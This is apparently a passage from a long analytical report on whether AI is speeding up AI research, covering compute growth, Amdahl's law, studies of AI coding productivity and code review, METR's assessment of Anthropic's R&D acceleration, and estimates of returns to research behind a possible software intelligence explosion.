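The table also assumes that data keep pace, but the stock of public code seems to grow by only about 30% a year. Even if a halving took 5.4 years, training tokens would have to grow by about 50% a year to reach the tenfold increase it requires. A method that only reduces the computation needed would leave the developer short of code, so efficiency gains shorten the wait only if they also let the model learn more from each token or if the developer finds the extra data sooner.

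### Whether growth will slow in the late 2020s

Epoch AI's article on compute at the leading companies makes the case for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their compute has been growing faster than the industry's. If they had a 20% share and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

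Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to increase its capital spending about 2.7-fold every year, if chips continued to offer 49% more performance per dollar each year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would grow to more than $7 trillion in 2029, or about 6% of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

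It still expects progress to continue. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would grow for years, newer chips would be better, and developers could train new models with the compute they already had.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* says that growth in compute, power and spending appears set to continue through 2030. Demand is strong. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon's rose by 39%. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Efficiency gains could also make AI products more profitable and so help pay for more chips. Meta told investors that it expects its Muse models to become more than ten times as cost-efficient to run within a year, though this is a forecast from a company that has to justify its spending.

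Given these lead times, compute will probably grow fast through 2027 and more slowly after that. Many of the data centres and factories needed for 2027 are already under construction, and the leading developers can still take a larger share of the world's chips. But a factory approved in 2027 will add little supply before 2030, however much customers offer to pay. Until then, extra supply has to come mainly from projects already planned, better use of existing factories, and chips that would otherwise go into phones or computers. A fall in investment could slow growth sooner. The research firm Gartner estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could lose value by 2030 if AI revenue falls short (The Business Times, *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings*, 2026).

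### Why AI speeds up software before hardware

A developer can use a software improvement almost immediately. If an AI agent finds a way to train a model with less compute, the developer can test it on existing chips within days and include it in the next run. Hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction, so Chan and colleagues focus on acceleration through software.

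TSMC uses Nvidia's AI tools in its factories to reduce defects, speed up production and increase the share of chips that work, according to Quartz (2026). These gains are possible without a new factory, but they are limited. If 80% of a factory's chips already work, eliminating every defect would raise its output of working chips by only 25%.

Chan and colleagues note that better chips already power better chip-design tools. AI could shorten the design work and produce chips that do more with the same materials. But a manufacturer still has to make and test each new design, and the chip still needs memory. While memory is the scarcest component, faster design will do little to increase the number of AI chips, although a design that needs less memory could.

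## How far faster coding speeds up software and AI research

Once the code is ready to run, a developer can test a software improvement on existing chips within days. Suppose a researcher at an AI company has an idea for choosing better training data. Someone writes a program for it, runs it on a small example and fixes the errors. A colleague reviews the program, and automatic tests check that it doesn't break the training code other teams rely on. The researcher then waits for free chips, runs the experiment, checks whether the improvement is real or a fluke, and repeats the test at a larger scale. The method goes into a major training run only after all this. If an AI agent writes the program in ten minutes instead of a day, it speeds up only the first of these steps.

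Most studies of AI coding count activity at one point along this path, such as commits, pull requests or releases. A commit is a saved set of changes. A pull request is a request for colleagues to check changes and merge them into the shared code. A release is a finished version that people can use.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and coding takes a share p of it. If coding becomes s times faster, it takes p/s, while everything else still takes 1 − p. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of:

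S = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If coding takes up half the time a job takes and becomes ten times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times faster. It can never become more than twice as fast, because the other half of the work remains even if coding takes no time.

| Coding's share of the job | Coding 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant coding |
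|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |

Faster coding also has diminishing returns. If coding takes half the time on a job, doubling its speed makes the whole job 33% faster, but going from ten times to a hundred times the original coding speed makes the job only 9% faster. After the tenfold speed-up, coding takes only 9% of the job's time. Doubling the speed of everything else would then bring the job from 1.8 to 3.3 times its original speed.

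Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same work as before, one step after another. In practice, when code takes less time to write, people also write extra tests, build tools they will use for an afternoon and try ideas that weren't worth a week of programming. Some of this extra work speeds up research in ways the formula leaves out, but much of it may have little value, so the amount of code can rise much faster than useful output.

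### What happened when developers used AI tools

Early experiments mostly measured the coding step by itself. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. In a randomised trial by METR, however, experienced open-source developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes this result as a snapshot of AI in early 2025. METR later collected new data, but according to Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, its estimates could not reliably establish how large the gains now are. The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The developers' mistaken belief is more relevant, because some of the evidence from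 AI companies relies on staff judging their own speed.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked code through to release, using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI could have been using it privately. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out an assigned task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

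| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Use of the finished software may have grown even less. On four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, although developers published more of them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or users need time to find them.

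They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output that reaches each stage and the human effort the stage requires, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. In a single stage where the two start with equal weight, unlimited code would therefore raise output by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Under Amdahl's law, output could double in the same situation, because people can spend the hours they save on the other steps, while this calculation holds their effort fixed.

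The study leaves out most enterprise and internal software, the kind AI laboratories write for themselves. He et al. examined such a case from inside a mid-sized software company, following 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit developers' use of AI tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the original level.

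AI did not necessarily cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends. They estimated a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods compared new users only with coworkers who had not yet started using AI. These gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

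The extra output was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Each doubling of spending therefore came with only about 13% more pull requests. This is only a rough measure of returns, because developers were still learning to use the tool and the spending figures leave out Cursor, a rival tool.

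Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

### More code and less human review

Pull requests at the company tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about 50%.

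The available measures show no collapse in code quality. Developers reversed no larger a share of merged changes than before, and AI-written changes were not especially likely to need a quick bug fix. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose by two-thirds. These measures would miss code that is hard to maintain and faults that take months to appear. Merging is also weaker evidence of quality when review is less thorough. Whitfill, Wu and colleagues found that project maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass automatic tests.

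Public projects also get little human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests written by AI agents in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. Agents wrote 72% of the comments on the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and found that review became rarer as signs of automation increased. Among what it calls fleet operators, the share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in a fixed set of active repositories.

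A company can remove the review bottleneck by reviewing less, but in AI research an unnoticed error can waste far more than a programmer's time. A faulty data filter might spoil an expensive training run or make a useless method look good. This damage appears later, and counts of merged code do not measure it.

### What the laboratories' figures count

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, but that share doesn't directly show how much faster the work went. If people had kept writing as much code as before and Claude's code were added to theirs, the company would have produced five times as much. But much of the extra code may be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, rather than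 the ten times that the share might suggest.

Anthropic's other prominent figure is that Claude completed 26% of research and development work in August with only high-level supervision. Anthropic used its own models to produce this figure. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), points out that in the same data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none fully autonomously. The share of tasks also doesn't measure their importance. One choice of training method may affect progress more than hundreds of bug fixes.

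OpenAI published a stricter measure, which groups internal research tasks by how long a person would need for them and counts how often its models succeed with and without human help. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. On tasks of four to eight hours, people had to step in during more than half of the successful attempts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This measure understates an agent's value as an assistant, because an agent that needs help twice in an afternoon can still save a researcher most of that afternoon. It is a better guide to how close AI is to running a research programme by itself.

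These are all the companies' own figures. The companies decide what counts as a task, who rates it and which results to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements.

Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and an individual's gain does not carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guessed that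 the true effect of a reported fourfold gain was like having staff who worked about 1.55 times as fast.

### How much faster Anthropic is making progress

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up research as a whole rose quickly during 2026. In its August risk report, the company said that AI made research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at a minimum of 1.5 times. A later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times.

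METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's staff would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The assessment draws on 11 weeks of access to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and about 15 interviews. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

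METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the pace would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This could be consistent with the employees' very large estimates. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 45% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would become 1.7 times faster. The real division of the work is unknown, and the polls are weak evidence.

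The new estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card mainly because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. The public Epoch index fits that reading, since the best score across all companies has risen at about the same rate since 2024.

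METR also lists reasons to doubt its own figure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work, and growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The bigger problem is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says that even the redacted evidence allows several interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI contributes.

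Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports two outside objections. Some sceptics said the redactions left the public report without enough empirical support, which is fair. Others pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. That does not refute METR's finding, because fast but steady growth in training compute can explain why models improve, but not why they now improve faster. The speed-up does cost money, though, because the agents need compute too.

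The difference between a speed-up of 1.7 and 2 matters for Anthropic's own rules. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

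### Naam's case that the feedback is too weak

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very fast progress, but he doubts that the improvements will compound. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If a strength of 1 is the threshold, as in Burtsev's reproduction number, his estimate puts the present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. Each improvement would then lead to another one a tenth to a fifth as large, and all the later improvements together would add between 11% and 25% to the first.

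Naam's evidence includes a gap between how AI models perform on benchmarks and in real research. He estimates from Epoch's index that GPT-5.6 Sol should complete tasks of about four hours 80% of the time. In OpenAI's data on real research, its models reached 80% without help only on tasks of about 15 minutes, a sixteenth as long. The July results were much the same as the average for the first seven months of the year. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. Researchers may also have given the models harder work as they improved, which would hide progress, and may sometimes have stepped in to save time when an agent would eventually have succeeded.

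He also argued, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that each gain in AI ability should speed up research by less than the one before, that progress needs ever more compute and money, and that AI progress had shown no sign of accelerating. He published these arguments in September 2026, before METR's report. If METR is right about Anthropic, the last argument no longer holds for that company.

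One reply to Naam is that gains take time to appear. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they began using AI, and twice as many only after roughly nine months. A laboratory also needs months to turn better research tools into a finished model, and may use the model internally before releasing it. Public data from September would therefore show little of the effect of agents that researchers had started using in the summer. But delays would also slow an explosion, because if every round of improvement takes most of a year to produce gains, even a self-sustaining loop will build up slowly.

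Another reply is that the bottlenecks are being automated too. The company's AI reviewers took over much of the checking within months. AI has also taken on research tasks that seemed safe from automation. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of designing new algorithms, which AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has begun to do. Each automated step raises the limit that Amdahl's law sets on the overall speed-up. If people still have to do 50% of the original work, the maximum speed-up is 2 times. At 20% it is 5 times, and at 5% it is 20 times.

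The last steps may be the hardest to automate. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but lags far behind them at choosing goals. Negotiating for access to documents that nobody has digitised is another task likely to remain human for some time, according to the Hindustan Times article. And if experiments have to wait for chips, automating every human task won't remove that delay.

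The writer Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous problems within a few years. Persistence and a wide search for overlooked ideas could bring similar results in AI research. Naam agrees that AI can become superhuman in fields like mathematics, because a computer can check a proof quickly and perfectly. Much AI research can't be checked that way, because a method that works in a small experiment can still fail in a large training run.

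METR's result and Naam's argument can both be correct, because AI can speed up research without the gains compounding. Cotra's headline warning, that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, depends on the gains compounding. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The pace over the next few years will be better evidence of compounding than a single doubling. Progress should stop accelerating once researchers have handed over the work that AI can do well if the gains compound only weakly, but should keep accelerating after that, even without faster growth in compute, if they compound strongly.

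## Whether research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find

Whether improvements in AI compound depends largely on r, the returns to research effort. Economists have estimated r in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the growth of research effort with the growth of its results. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, they put r at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. At that value, doubling research effort would raise productivity by about 25%, and doubling productivity would take nearly nine times the effort. Epoch AI repeated the calculation and got 0.25, which means doubling productivity would take sixteen times the effort.

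Computer hardware shows that returns to research can stay high even as ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for the graphics chips used in AI. These estimates may be too high. If they are right, each halving took more spending than the last, but computing power per dollar doubled each time cumulative spending grew by only 10–15%.

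### When progress speeds up on its own

The equation for the growth of ideas that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 can describe both cases. With research effort E in place of the number of researchers, it becomes:

dA/dt = δ · A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is now the quality of AI software, and δ is the productivity of research. The exponent λ measures crowding, and β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If β = 0.5, for example, the same effort produces 71% of the earlier percentage growth after software doubles in quality.

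Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ · E^λ / A^β

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of automated researchers, so effort is proportional to software quality, and E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation, with c for the combined constants, gives:

growth rate = c · A^(λ−β)

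The ratio r is λ divided by β. If r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, growth slows down. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so doubling times shrink when r is above 1 and lengthen when it is below.

Researchers can estimate r from data on years when people did the research. If software and effort both grow at steady rates, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, or software's growth rate would change, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and recommend it only for rough calculations.

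The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected allow such a calculation. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year while staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold, r was between 1 and 1.6. But their estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, which puts r between 0.4 and 3.3. The calculation also attributes all the efficiency growth to the growth in staff, although the compute for their experiments was growing too.

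### How fast AI software has improved

Eth and Davidson gathered estimates of how long efficiency has taken to double.

| Field | What became more efficient | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (OpenAI) | Running | 2012–2017 | 15 months |
| Image recognition (OpenAI) | Training | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Image recognition (Epoch AI) | Training | 2012–2022 | 9 months |
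| Language models (Epoch AI) | Training | 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Language models (informal analysis) | Cost of running | From November 2021 | 3.6 months |
| Algorithms of all kinds, median | Running, on large datasets | Several decades | About 34 months |

The 95% confidence interval for training language models is 5 to 14 months. The running-cost figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins as well as better software, so Eth and Davidson estimate about six months for both training and running. Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of 4.5 months for training. They also cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability chosen.

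The two training figures for image recognition differ partly because they were calculated differently. OpenAI tracked how much compute was needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the results of many systems to calculate an average gain. Erdil and colleagues find neither approach fully satisfactory. A new method may save more compute in a large application than in a small one, and a narrow test may become easier much faster than a broad one, so no single number describes all the progress.

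*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a further weakness of the statistical approach when it is applied to language models. The data show how much compute each developer used, but they don't fully capture the quality of its methods. If developers take that quality into account when choosing their compute budgets, the effects of compute and method quality are hard to separate. For example, a developer may save its largest training run for its best method. The estimated effect of compute would then include some of the improvement that the method produced.

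### Estimates of the returns to research

The best data on r come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The number of tests depends on computing resources as well as labour, so this is not quite the r that matters when the workforce grows but the supply of chips stays fixed.

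In the other fields it studied, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years. It measured effort by the number of people who had published relevant work. It started from a wide range of plausible values for r and used Bayesian statistics to find which best fitted the data. With only one data point per field, it could not test whether the equation itself fitted.

Chan and colleagues rely on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which also measured effort from publications. The table compares these results with two estimates that adjust the data by judgement, one from Eth and Davidson and one from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which builds on their work.

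| Source | Subject | Data and method | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess program | Playing strength and number of tests over time | 0.83 | 0.5–1.1 (95%) |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | Average gain in training efficiency, number of authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | Reinforcement learning | Average gain in data efficiency, number of authors | 1.6 | Includes 1 |
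| Epoch AI | Solvers for logic problems | Average gain in efficiency, number of authors | 3.5 | Includes 1 |
| Epoch AI | Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | Average gain in efficiency, number of authors | 1.1 | Includes 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three areas of AI research | Average gain in training efficiency, publications | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71, 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software on fixed hardware | Judgement based on earlier estimates | – | 0.5–2 |
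| Forethought | AI software on fixed hardware | Judgement based on the image-recognition estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the statistical ranges is entirely above 1. The results are also less independent than the number of rows suggests, since several use similar data and the same equation. Epoch AI gives most weight to the chess estimate and concludes that the data are not strong evidence for a software-driven explosion. Chan and colleagues take similar evidence as a sign that diminishing returns would not prevent one. Epoch AI's reading is safer because the data cannot show whether the true value is above or below 1.

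The estimate from Forethought shows how much depends on judgement. It starts from 1.4, the value for image recognition, and makes five adjustments.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and better tools add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
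| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Forethought's first adjustment doubles r to reflect how many extra researchers at the old ability level would be as useful as one round of improvement in ability. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying r by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. If the other steps stayed the same, multiplying by 1.7 would give a final value of almost exactly 1, and multiplying by 2.5 would give 1.5. Without this adjustment, the final value would be 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much more useful researchers become as their ability improves, which nobody has measured for AI research.

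### A tenfold acceleration in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work out how fast progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right. Those estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 across the three areas, so r is about 1.4. The growth rate of software quality, A, would then be proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of A would raise the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling would therefore take about 76% as long as the one before.

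The growth rate reaches ten times its original level after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next few take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. Chan and colleagues round up to nine doublings and add them together:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, progress that would have taken a year at the original pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes full automation from the start, a constant r, and no bottlenecks from compute or data.

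The result also depends on λ and β separately, even if r stays the same. The next table repeats the calculation with other values and the same first doubling of 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 76% | 17 months | About 370-fold |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 87% | 31 months | 100,000-fold |
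| 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 97% | About 10 years | 10²⁰-fold |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 115% | Never | – |

Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but almost doubles the time. It also means software has to improve 100,000-fold before progress is ten times as fast, and there may not be that much room. Forethought guesses that the first fully automated research systems will be between a million-fold and 10¹⁶-fold below the limits of software efficiency. As software approaches those limits, r must fall below 1.

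The third row uses Forethought's median values, except that λ is reduced from 0.6 to 0.3 because compute for experiments stays fixed. Progress then accelerates so slowly that software would reach its limits long before the pace had risen tenfold. Forethought still expects rapid progress because it assumes that automated researchers will immediately make software progress about eight times as fast. With every parameter at its median, the feedback loop raises that speed by less than 50% before progress starts to slow. Across its whole range of assumptions, Forethought gives a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

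In the last row, doublings take 4.5 months, then 5.2, 5.9 and 6.8. An r below 1 rules out continuing acceleration, but progress could still be fast at first if the automated workforce were productive from the start. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

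The length of the first doubling matters as much as the exponents, because all the times in the table are proportional to it. If the first doubling took eight months, Epoch AI's estimate for training language models up to 2023, 17 months would become about 31. If it took one month, 17 months would become about four.

The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each newcomer made the others more productive. Economists usually assume λ is below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Erdil and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort.

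The high value probably reflects the limits of the data. Erdil and colleagues show that determining all three unknowns in the equation requires at least four measurements of software quality over time, along with data on effort. An average growth rate compares only two points in time, so it gives some information about the ratio of λ to β but hardly any about their separate values. The 17-month figure depends on the separate values, so it is much less certain than the estimate of r, which is itself uncertain.

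### Gains that came from growing compute

These estimates may be too high because compute grew rapidly throughout the period they cover, and many better methods help mainly in large training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind most language models, which greatly improves performance in large training runs but makes relatively little difference in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

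Suppose a new design halves the compute needed for a small run and cuts it tenfold for a very large one. As budgets grow, the measured efficiency gain rises from twofold to tenfold without any further research. An estimate of r would attribute that increase to research, although the increase would stop if budgets stopped growing.

The image-recognition data give an idea of how large this effect could be. Forethought argues that OpenAI's measure largely avoids the problem because it tracks a fixed level of ability, whereas Epoch AI's includes gains at new scales. Efficiency doubled every 16 months on OpenAI's measure and every nine months on Epoch AI's, so Forethought multiplies r by 9/16. Applying the same factor to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 would lower it to about 0.8. But the two measures also differ in period and method, so scale may not explain the whole gap.

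Estimates of r may be too low because most cover only the main training run and leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning or giving a model better tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which individual improvements of this kind often helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute, though only in particular areas. They think counting such gains could raise r by up to a factor of two. To allow for fixed hardware, they then cut their overall range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. They also expect automated researchers to find ways of learning more from small experiments. How much compute research needs for experiments is a separate question, and a shortage could stop an acceleration even if r is above 1.

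### Who counts as a researcher

It is hard to decide whose work produced an improvement. Erdil and colleagues recall that Bloom and his co-authors wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up. Research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes had contributed, and Bloom's team did not know how to add it up.

Research effort in AI is hard to measure because ideas from one part of the field often help another, and companies use academic work. Counting only authors who write about language models leaves out these contributions, while a broader count includes many people whose work had no effect on the progress being measured.

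The choice of whom to count as researchers can change r a great deal. Suppose efficiency triples each year. If the number of specialists doubles each year, the naive method gives an r of about 1.6. If a wider group that grows by 40% a year did the work, r is about 3.3. Chan and colleagues note that leaving out neighbouring fields distorts the estimate only if their labour grew at a different rate. It probably did in a young field, because a new specialty usually grows faster than the wider field around it.

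Eth and Davidson's estimate of r for algorithms in general relies on a loose proxy for research effort. They divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer-science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. But most programmers do not invent algorithms, and many of the people who invent them work outside the United States. Eth and Davidson advise readers not to put much trust in the estimate.

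Better statistics cannot fully solve the problem. Erdil and colleagues suggest that researchers would ideally try several measures of effort and keep the one that best explains progress. In practice, they often find that no measure explains it significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. That assumption is obviously wrong over the long run, so the data must contain little information.

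### Training efficiency and running efficiency

The derivation of r > 1 assumed that software would need less compute to run, so the same chips could run more AI researchers. Most estimates for AI instead measure training efficiency, or how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. The estimate for reinforcement learning measures how little data a system needs. Neither directly measures how fast an automated workforce would grow, and Epoch AI warns that the threshold of 1 does not always have its usual meaning for these measures.

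More efficient training can still increase the effective number of researchers, since a developer can use the compute it saves to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues show that the derivation still works if this number rises in proportion to training efficiency, but they call this assumption questionable. The true effect could be larger if a gain in ability helps more than the same gain in numbers, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may never find what one brilliant researcher would. It could be smaller if a model trained with twice the compute is only slightly better at research.

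Some evidence suggests that running efficiency and training efficiency improve at similar rates. In OpenAI's image-recognition data, running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. For language models, running costs seem to have fallen faster than training costs, but some of that decline came from better chips and lower prices. If running efficiency did improve faster than training efficiency with the same research effort, the estimates based on training would understate r.

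An automated workforce would benefit from cheaper copies and better ones at the same time, so an estimate based on either gain alone would be too low. Chan and colleagues say a proper measure should combine the two, but nobody yet knows how to weigh one against the other.

### Limits on parallel work and the time between rounds

Even an accurate estimate of r would describe only the conditions in which researchers measured it. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked the equation mainly against growth of a few percent a year. An explosion would involve growth hundreds of times faster.

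In the 17-month example, the equation eventually gives impossible results. The ninth doubling takes about 16 days and brings the effective workforce to about 500 times its original size. If r stayed constant, the thirtieth doubling would take little more than an hour. Infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period, so software would become infinitely good about 19 months after the start, two months after progress had become ten times as fast.

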